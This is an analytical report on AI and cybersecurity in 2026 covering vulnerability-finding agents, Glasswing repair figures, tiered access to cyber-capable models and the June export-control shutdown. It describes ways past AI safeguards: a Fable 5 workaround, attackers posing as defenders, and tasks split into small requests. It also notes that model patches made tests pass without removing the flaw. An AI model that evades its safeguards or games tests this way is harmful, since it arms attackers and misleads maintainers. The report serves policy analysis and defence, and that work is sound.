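Google uses an AI agent called Big Sleep to find software flaws and another, CodeMender, to fix them. State-linked groups do similar research. Google described Chinese and North Korean activity in May 2026 that included a group called UNC2814 using Gemini to look for flaws in the built-in software of TP-Link devices.

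Defenders also use AI to write exploits. CodeMender builds and runs exploits to check whether a flaw is exploitable, Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. It does this in a sandbox, an isolated test environment that the customer controls. Without this check, a programmer could spend days on a flaw that no attacker could use. In October, Google promoted a single model, Gemini 4 Carbon, as better than its rivals at finding, exploiting and fixing flaws, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*.

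Models have quickly become better at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that they found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the beginning of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Researchers already know the answers on such a test, but nobody knows how many flaws ordinary software has, so a person has to check the model's findings there.

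### Anthropic's public ledger

The best public record of what happens after a model finds a flaw comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on April 7, 2026 to let companies and open-source projects look for flaws with its strongest models. Anthropic also scans open-source software, reports flaws to the maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who look after a program) and publishes running totals. Openwall (2026), an open-source security site, recorded the May figures for reports and repairs, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

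| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

The security company VulnCheck counted far fewer fixes than Anthropic's 629. It found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the two counts and concludes that the 629 include VulnCheck's 217. Anthropic's figure covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, even if they never answered the report.

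The difference matters most for the trend. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 new fixes between September 8 and November 2, while Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives Anthropic's own total of repairs as 421 in early September, so that total rose by 208 over roughly the same period. Garrity, who also wrote VulnCheck's November analysis, suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger closely enough. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which gives it a reason to be blunt, but its count of the ledger is accurate.

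Even on Anthropic's figures, repairs are far behind. There were 164 days between the two dates in the table:

repairs per day = (629 − 97) / 164 ≈ 3.2

time to repair the rest = (5,087 − 629) / 3.2 ≈ 1,390 days, or 3.8 years

This calculation is only a rough guide, because many reports were recent and some of the reported flaws will turn out not to need fixing. It also leaves out the findings that Anthropic has not yet reported. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* estimated that just getting the existing backlog to maintainers would take about 2.4 years at the June pace. Other researchers, or attackers, may find the same flaws in the meantime.

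### How many of the findings are real

Anthropic pays outside security firms to check findings before it reports them. By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. Because human review is the slowest part of the process, Anthropic had also sent 3,225 reports to maintainers without it, including to some who had asked for everything. Anthropic warns that these direct reports may include false positives, although Poireault describes the flaws in the ledger as validated.

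Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had a much worse experience. Anthropic sent the project 45 reports. Of the 34 that curl had published, it decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck thinks this casts doubt on the 94.2% figure.

The two results may be compatible. The outside firms reviewed only about 17% of the findings and prioritized those that looked most serious. They also count a real bug as valid even if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it or somebody has already reported it. A maintainer asks more narrowly whether the bug is a security problem in that program. Other developers have examined curl closely for years, so its remaining flaws are probably harder to find than those in a neglected program. The 94.2% is therefore a poor guide to how useful a maintainer will find the next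 report.

Claude also overstates how serious flaws are. Garrity found that, among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high severity, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers can't use the ratings to decide what to fix first if nearly everything is rated urgent.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws it could credit Anthropic with finding, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if maintainers had fixed the flaws before attackers found them, which is the project's purpose. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare the 442 with similar flaws that went unreported for longer.

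### Repairs written by models

Maintainers would have less to do if models could also write the repairs. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of 1Password, which makes a password manager, tested this with ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complicated flaws. They varied how much the models could test and revise their work, and whether the instructions were correct and complete. They counted a repair as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change what the program did.

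Both models had a low success rate at repairing flaws. They often blocked only some of the ways to trigger a flaw, or added a check that made the tests pass without removing the cause. Some repairs subtly changed how the program behaved. A faulty repair can be worse than none, because the maintainer may close the report and stop looking.

The researchers concluded that highly automated repair is currently more likely to cause or hide problems than to fix known flaws. They tested six flaws that they had chosen for their difficulty, so this conclusion may be too broad. Many flaws need only a simple correction, and newer models may do better on the hard ones. Still, the test supports their advice that engineers who know the program should supervise the work, so automated repair still depends on the people who are already overloaded.

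### Proofs for 123 libraries

Another approach, formal verification, avoids much of the checking by proving mathematically that a program has a certain property. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to do this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) covers 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years.

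The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Such testing can find crashes but can't rule them out. Even a 10-byte file has 256¹⁰ possible contents, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, which would take about 38 billion years to test at a million per second. A proof covers every input up to its stated limit.

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes a result too long for anyone to read, but a separate program checks each step. People only need to make sure that the checker is sound and that it checked the statement they care about. This is a large advantage over the flaw reports, where a person has to find out whether Claude is right.

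The proofs are fairly narrow. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will not crash or make a memory error. The proofs do not cover other ways of using the same libraries. They also would not rule out a flaw like the one behind the criminals' zero-day that Google found in 2026, where the program worked as written but its developer had trusted something that should have been checked.

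### From a repair to every user

A model can find a flaw in hours, but a repair has to pass through several organisations before it protects anyone. The maintainer of the affected library confirms the flaw, designs a correction and tests that nothing else breaks. Companies that build the library into their own products then have to release new versions. Each user then has to install the update, sometimes after testing it and finding a time when the system can be offline. Anthropic's 629 repairs had reached only the maintainers' own releases, and the company notes that this does not guarantee many people have installed them.

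AI adds work at the start of this chain. In a May update quoted by longform.social, Anthropic wrote that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design fixes. Cornelißen notes that by late October, curl was accepting reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public because it was receiving so many. This saves its maintainers work, but attackers can read the reports too.

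Releasing a patch also puts anyone who doesn't install it at risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that the AI framework did this without human involvement. If attackers can do this faster, users have less time to update.

Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw becoming public (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). If both figures applied to the same flaw, an organisation that patched it on day 87 could be exposed to active attacks for about 80 days. However,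 the figures come from different data, and the first attack on a flaw may be against a different organisation.

Zorz (2026), in *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*, reports that at 1,293 firms, between 86% and 97% of unrepaired serious flaws were at least 90 days old. These firms could still be repairing most flaws sooner than that, because the figures leave out flaws that have already been repaired. Suppose a firm learns of ten flaws a month, repairs nine within a week and never repairs the tenth. After three years, about 33 of its 36 leftover flaws are over 90 days old, even though it repaired 90% of all flaws within a week.

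### Small ministries, universities and think tanks

Small ministries and think tanks mostly use software that others wrote, so AI that finds flaws helps them only after the developer releases an update and someone installs it. Universities may have more technical staff, but their departments often run separate systems, and there may be no complete list of them. All three hold information that spies want but have fewer people to protect it than a large company does.

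Defenders don't need to treat every flaw as equally urgent. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, found that real attacks concentrate on a small group of flaws. They recommend prioritizing flaws by how likely attackers are to exploit them, how exposed the system is and how much damage could follow. For an office with one technician, that usually means starting with email and remote-access systems that anyone on the internet can reach. Automatic updates will patch most laptops, and with a hosted email service, the provider patches the servers. An automatic update may occasionally break something, but for a small office that is usually less risky than staying exposed for months.

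AI detection is harder for a small organisation to use alone, because someone has to investigate the alarms. One technician can't check a hundred a month on top of their other work. A government cyber agency or a shared security provider could investigate alarms for many organisations, and would be more likely to notice the same false briefing arriving at several think tanks.

The campaign that Dream found did not exploit a software flaw, so updates would not have stopped it. The same may be true of TA415's emails about US-China economic relations. SecurityWeek's *Details Emerge on Chinese Hacking Operation Impersonating US Lawmaker* reports that the group tried to get lasting access through a remote-connection feature of Visual Studio Code, a legitimate programming tool, instead of conventional malware. A scanner that looks only for malicious files could miss this. A think tank with few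 programmers could block the feature for everyone else without needing an AI model or a fix from a maintainer.

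## The dual-use question: who should have access to capable models

A model that can find a flaw in a ministry's email server is useful both to the technician who runs the server and to a spy who wants to read the mail. Such a model is dual-use, meaning that it serves both attack and defence. The term also applies to a capability both sides need, such as understanding code well enough to see where it fails, and to a tool both sides can use, such as Cobalt Strike, which security testers and attackers both run. A single request to a model is dual-use if either side might have typed it.

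Single requests are the hardest to judge. A developer can take months to decide whether to release a capability, and the seller of a security tool can vet each buyer, but an automatic filter has to judge a request in seconds from little more than its text. A security test usually differs from a crime because the system's owner has given permission. OpenAI counts dual-use activity as abuse if it is malicious, unauthorised or goes beyond what the owner authorised, but the wording of a request may not show whether any of these apply. Attackers have also posed to models as security staff or students, so a stated purpose doesn't prove that a request is legitimate.

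Requests that look legitimate individually can be harmful in sequence. An administrator or a spy might ask which version of a mail server an organisation runs, whether that version has known flaws, and how to check for one of them. GTG-1002's operators exploited this by dividing their intrusions into small technical jobs. A filter that checks one request at a time can miss the pattern, but a developer that keeps records can look for it afterwards. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its Fable models for 30 days for this kind of monitoring, though an attacker may have finished before anyone notices.

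Anthropic deals with the uncertainty by blocking more requests than it strictly needs to. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers that block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as looking for security flaws, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A wider margin stops more attackers but also turns away more honest users. Much of the argument about access is over who should be exempt from these blocks.

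### The case for wide access

Supporters of wide access argue that attack and defence need the same skills, that limits on access hurt defenders more than attackers, and that defenders can use that access to protect systems in time.

In *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (2026), O'Shei, who teaches app development at Université Paris 8, argues that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as writing an exploit for it. This is nearly true of research into software flaws, where Google's CodeMender builds exploits to learn which flaws matter. It is less true of the rest of an intrusion, since most defenders never need to hide an implant or search a stranger's mailbox. Defenders also have to repair programs without breaking them, which most attackers never need to do. But the newest models are most impressive at finding and exploiting flaws, so limits on that ability will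 always hinder defenders to some extent.

Developers can let more defenders benefit from a capable model by controlling what users receive. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could have its most capable model scan their code. They get a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot give the model instructions. This is enough for a company that wants its own program repaired, but not for an investigator taking apart an unfamiliar implant, who needs to ask follow-up questions.

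Restrictions on AI models get in defenders' way. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers only to approved organisations, answered 95% of advanced cyber requests. The standard model answered 1.5%, and the version for the lower tier of vetted users answered 2%, so that level of vetting gave users almost no extra help with these requests.

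Attackers have other options. Some combine Claude Code with Chinese models, and others may run models on their own machines. Some steal access. Anthropic found that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys during break-ins and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

Supporters of limits can reply that a substitute matters only if it is as good as the restricted model. A stolen ordinary key gives a thief only the standard model with its usual safeguards. To get a less restricted version, the thief needs a vetted user's credentials, which are harder to exploit. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, vetted users must replace their keys at least every seven days, so the ShinyHunters affiliates could not have used a stolen one for three weeks. From December 15, 2026, the programme will no longer allow long-lived keys. OpenAI accepts requests to its restricted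 GPT-6 Cyber model only from approved internet addresses.

Evidence is mixed on whether defenders can use access in time. O'Shei writes that an automated OpenAI system found and patched hundreds of flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks are now using GPT-6 Cyber. These organisations have staff who can act on a finding quickly. Many open-source projects have a backlog of repairs, which suggests that finding flaws is no longer their main difficulty. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, compared with $4 million it had given in direct donations. The credits pay for a model's work but not for the time volunteers spend checking it.

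The best reply is that much defensive work doesn't depend on software maintainers. For example, an analyst who uses a model to understand an implant can remove it from the victim's network the same day.

### The case for limits

Supporters of limiting access claim that the strongest models have capabilities that substitutes lack, that developers can tell legitimate users from malicious ones well enough, and that defenders use the delay in attackers' access to fix their systems.

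Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives results on two cybersecurity tests that bear on the first claim. In the table, Mythos is the less restricted version of Anthropic's strongest model, and Opus is the model the company recommends for most everyday work.

| Model | CyScenarioBench | CVE Rediscovery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | 89.6% |
| Opus 5.5, without safeguards | 67.6% | 81.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | 78.3% |
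| GPT-6 Cyber | 61% | Not given |

Mythos 5.2 is clearly ahead of Opus 5.5, and a modest lead could matter a great deal in a long operation. Suppose that an intrusion needs five tasks in a row, that the models succeed at each as often as they do on CyScenarioBench, and that one result doesn't affect the next:

Mythos 5.2: 0.763⁵ ≈ 26%

Opus 5.5: 0.676⁵ ≈ 14%

The comparison with OpenAI is less exact because the two companies' CyScenarioBench scores come from different tasks. The table also doesn't include a downloadable model, which is the most important substitute. Opus 5.5 already beats Mythos 5.1, so a more ordinary model may soon be able to do what only the top model of an earlier version could.

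Other evidence suggests that any lead is short. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that, a month after Anthropic launched its Mythos Preview model, GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as that model at finding and exploiting flaws. Anthropic expects cheap, fast models with powerful cyber abilities soon, according to IDM. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that most assessments put China slightly less than a year away from comparable models, if it doesn't have them already.

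If China does have such a model, American limits will do little to stop the Chinese groups allowed to use it. The limits could still hold back North Korean groups, criminals and Chinese contractors without access to it. Developers may also misjudge what they are releasing, which is a reason to start with few users. Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had underestimated its models' real-world cyber capabilities.

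The claim's main weakness is that it relies on tests. GTG-20006 broke into ministries and drone suppliers without the strongest models, and nobody has measured how much more it would have achieved with them.

Spies are difficult to tell from legitimate users because they are practised at passing identity checks. North Korean workers have already used doctored documents to get jobs, and a company that hired one into its security team might give them its access to a restricted model. A record of honest security work doesn't prove that someone is trustworthy either. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the affiliate had also broken into and extorted. Bug bounty hunters can apply for Anthropic's lowest tier of vetted access.

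Vetting can still be worthwhile if it makes mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 10,000 applicants are attackers, and that vetting rejects 90% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else:

attackers approved = 50 × 0.1 = 5

honest applicants rejected = 9,950 × 0.05 ≈ 500

Five attackers are far fewer than 50, but an intelligence service might need only one approved account. OpenAI tells applicants that it doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse, and it relies on them in combination with other safeguards. An attacker who passes the checks also leaves a name, documents and a record of activity, which investigators can examine if the account is misused.

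Both companies justify limits on access as a way to give defenders time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the period before attackers have equivalent models a "defender's window". The window closes when attackers get a comparable model without effective safeguards, and there is no public date for that. OpenAI had a model comparable to Anthropic's within about a month, but it reserved the least restricted version for vetted users. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version of Anthropic's model followed in less than three months, with safeguards against hacking.

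The backlog of repairs shows that defenders have used only part of this time. The public totals for open-source software leave out flaws that companies in Project Glasswing fixed in their own products, so they understate, by an unknown amount, what the delay achieved.

### One model, different safeguards

Tiered access is meant to satisfy both sides by giving vetted users capabilities that the general public does not get. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone with a paid plan can use Fable. When its safeguards flag a cybersecurity request, most Claude applications pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos has fewer restrictions and costs the same per word, so a customer's access to it depends mainly on Anthropic's approval.

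Anthropic's verification programme is open to individuals as well as organisations, although *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the model's users as vetted organisations. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest tier, Defense Access, with a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID. That tier includes Mythos 5.2 and covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether flaws are real. Developing exploits requires a higher tier, which only organisations can get. Anthropic bans everyone from some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

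OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. Its terms as of late November compare with Anthropic's as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Tier open to individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue |
| Newest models with relaxed safeguards for an individual | Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Offensive testing | Red Team Access, up to 75 people per organisation | Daybreak Red, organisations only |
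| Most restricted access | Specialized Access, up to 25 people, reviewed with the US government | GPT-6 Cyber, which needs separate approval |
| Work for clients | Separate approval for each service | Not allowed under Daybreak; OpenAI has a partner programme |

In the spring, OpenAI favoured wider access than Anthropic did. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plans for verified users with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI's action plan that spring argued against restricting advanced models to a small approved group, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. For individuals, the positions have since reversed. An independent researcher can apply to use Anthropic's newest model with relaxed safeguards, but OpenAI's newest, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard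 safeguards for users who have only Daybreak Blue.

According to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, OpenAI is most cautious with GPT-6 Cyber, which only a small number of customers could use at first because of fears that it could supercharge attacks. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement says the model is trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should help keep an honest tester's agent out of other people's systems, but it is less useful against a spy who lies about which systems they have permission to test.

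Approval also takes time. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. A ministry that applies only after discovering a break-in could lose two days waiting. If it hires an outside firm, the firm needs its own approval to use these models for clients. Small ministries and think tanks would do better to apply, or choose a firm that already has approval, before they need help.

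### The June 2026 shutdown

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the restriction as the first known US use of export-control powers of this kind.

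The two sides disagree about what went wrong. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround in Fable 5 that gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company understood that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular program's code and fix any flaws, a routine defensive task.

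Anthropic then tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how a flaw could be exploited, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. If these results are right, the workaround gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so anyone with the same material could check. The comparison covers only the Amazon report, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the government may have had other evidence that the comparison does not address.

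Experts at the Commerce Department, which imposed the export controls, may not have shared the government's alarm. According to Anthropic, researchers at the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls on June 30, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed.

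Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which hinders defenders as well.

Anthropic supports giving government a legal power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it has also begun drafting a common scale for how serious a bypass is. The current draft measures how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's account, the June case would score low on the first measure. A scale written by companies that sell or host such models will carry more weight if governments and independent researchers can also apply it.

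### No known cyber misuse through August

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models through August. The only misuse of these models it reported was one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on their output without permission. This is encouraging, but strong safeguards are only one possible explanation.

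Few attackers may have had the chance. Until June 9, only selected organisations could use a Mythos-class model. Fable 5 was then available for three days, disappeared until July 1 and had two more months before the end of August. That is about 65 days of the nine months the report covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic would normally find 12 notable cyber operations in nine months, so about three in 65 days. If they occur independently and all use Fable, the chance of finding none is about 5%:

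e⁻³ ≈ 5%

If only one attacker in five had switched to Fable, the expected number would be 0.6 and the chance of finding none would be about 55%. Attackers with a working system built on Opus had little reason to rebuild it in the first weeks.

Misuse may also have gone undetected. Someone using a stolen account can look like its owner, and investigators may not discover an August operation until the following months. If Fable passes a flagged request to an Opus model, an attack that begins on Fable could continue on Opus. Anthropic does not explain whether it would count this as misuse of Fable, Opus or both.

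Counting the malicious accounts that had requests blocked by the safeguards on Fable would help tell these explanations apart. Many such accounts and no successful misuse would be good evidence that the safeguards work, while almost none would suggest that attackers were not trying or that investigators could not recognise them. The August figure also dates from before Anthropic expanded its verification programme in October, so it cannot show whether wider access to Mythos is safe.

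### Who is left out

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* reports that each had to meet security requirements and that Anthropic intended to widen the programme's geographic reach. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India* names India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the new countries. Apart from India, all are rich US allies. This partial list does not include Thailand, Afghanistan or Indonesia, where attackers using AI agents targeted government systems.

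Anthropic's selection of members favours large systems. For most members, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries*. This is a reasonable way to protect as many people as possible when places are limited. But the foreign ministry of a country with five million people would rarely qualify on that basis, even if its files were very valuable to spies.

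A smaller government can apply for ordinary vetted access, but the conditions are easier for a well-funded security team to meet. Anthropic's Red Team Access requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls, and a government team must also show offensive-security certifications, published work or a redacted test report. OpenAI's August terms made business applicants responsible for all activity on their approved credentials and removed the usual limits on their liability. Government bodies are exempt from the liability clause if the law forbids them to accept it, but a small think tank may hesitate to sign.

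Some governments may also be unwilling to depend on American approval. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access, its top tier, with the US government, so a foreign electricity company would have to accept Washington seeing its plans to test its grid. The June shutdown showed that access can end overnight, and US organisations got Mythos 5 back first when the shutdown eased.

Financial help for defenders has so far gone mainly to Americans. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidise access for defenders with few resources, starting in the United States. OpenAI says it also wants to help defenders around the world.

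O'Shei worries that independent open-source maintainers may face a flood of findings from other people's AI tools without the budget for tools of their own. Defense Access partly addresses this by letting maintainers apply as individuals, but it doesn't help those who prefer to stay anonymous or can't pay for a plan.

The best defence of selective access is that organisations without access to the models can still benefit from the repairs. If a Glasswing member fixes a flaw in an email server, every ministry that installs the update benefits, including those that could never have joined. Shared fixes do little for software that only one government uses, or for an office that needs help investigating a break-in.

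### Publishing threat reports that attackers also read

Reports on attacks raise a similar problem, because attackers can learn a technique from the same description that helps defenders recognise it. Anthropic publishes its cases because it believes it has a responsibility to disclose misuse and hopes other developers will recognise the same patterns on their own services. But attackers study defensive material too. The ShinyHunters affiliate who claimed to have earned bug bounties appeared to collect other people's flaw reports to research particular targets.

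It is hard to tell how much harm publication does. Anthropic described how GTG-1002 worked in a November 2025 report, and by September 2026 it had found the same approach in every class of attacker it investigated. Some of these attackers may have read the report, but they could also have downloaded a public framework that automates attacks in much the same way, or worked out the idea from using Claude Code. The timing alone doesn't show that the report spread the method.

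Withholding details also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check the report, as in the GTG-1002 case, and a small university outside the private sharing group does not learn what to look for. Publishers can reduce the conflict by describing what happened without explaining how to repeat it. Readers can judge a case from the targets, the stolen data, the AI's role and the evidence for attribution, and instructions for defeating safeguards add little.

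Sharing findings privately before publishing them can also help. Anthropic has promised to give US government partners its threat reports before publication, and it launched a programme in which researchers can submit possible bypasses of Fable 5's cyber safeguards for review. A developer can then fix a weakness before describing it publicly, as software maintainers do with security flaws. The delay needs a limit, because other developers' models may have the same weakness without the developers knowing it.

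Technical indicators are a harder case because attackers can also use them to learn which of their files and servers investigators have found. A published list might be out of date within days against a group like GTG-20006, which automated the reworking of its malware. It could still help a ministry search its old records and find a break-in from months earlier.
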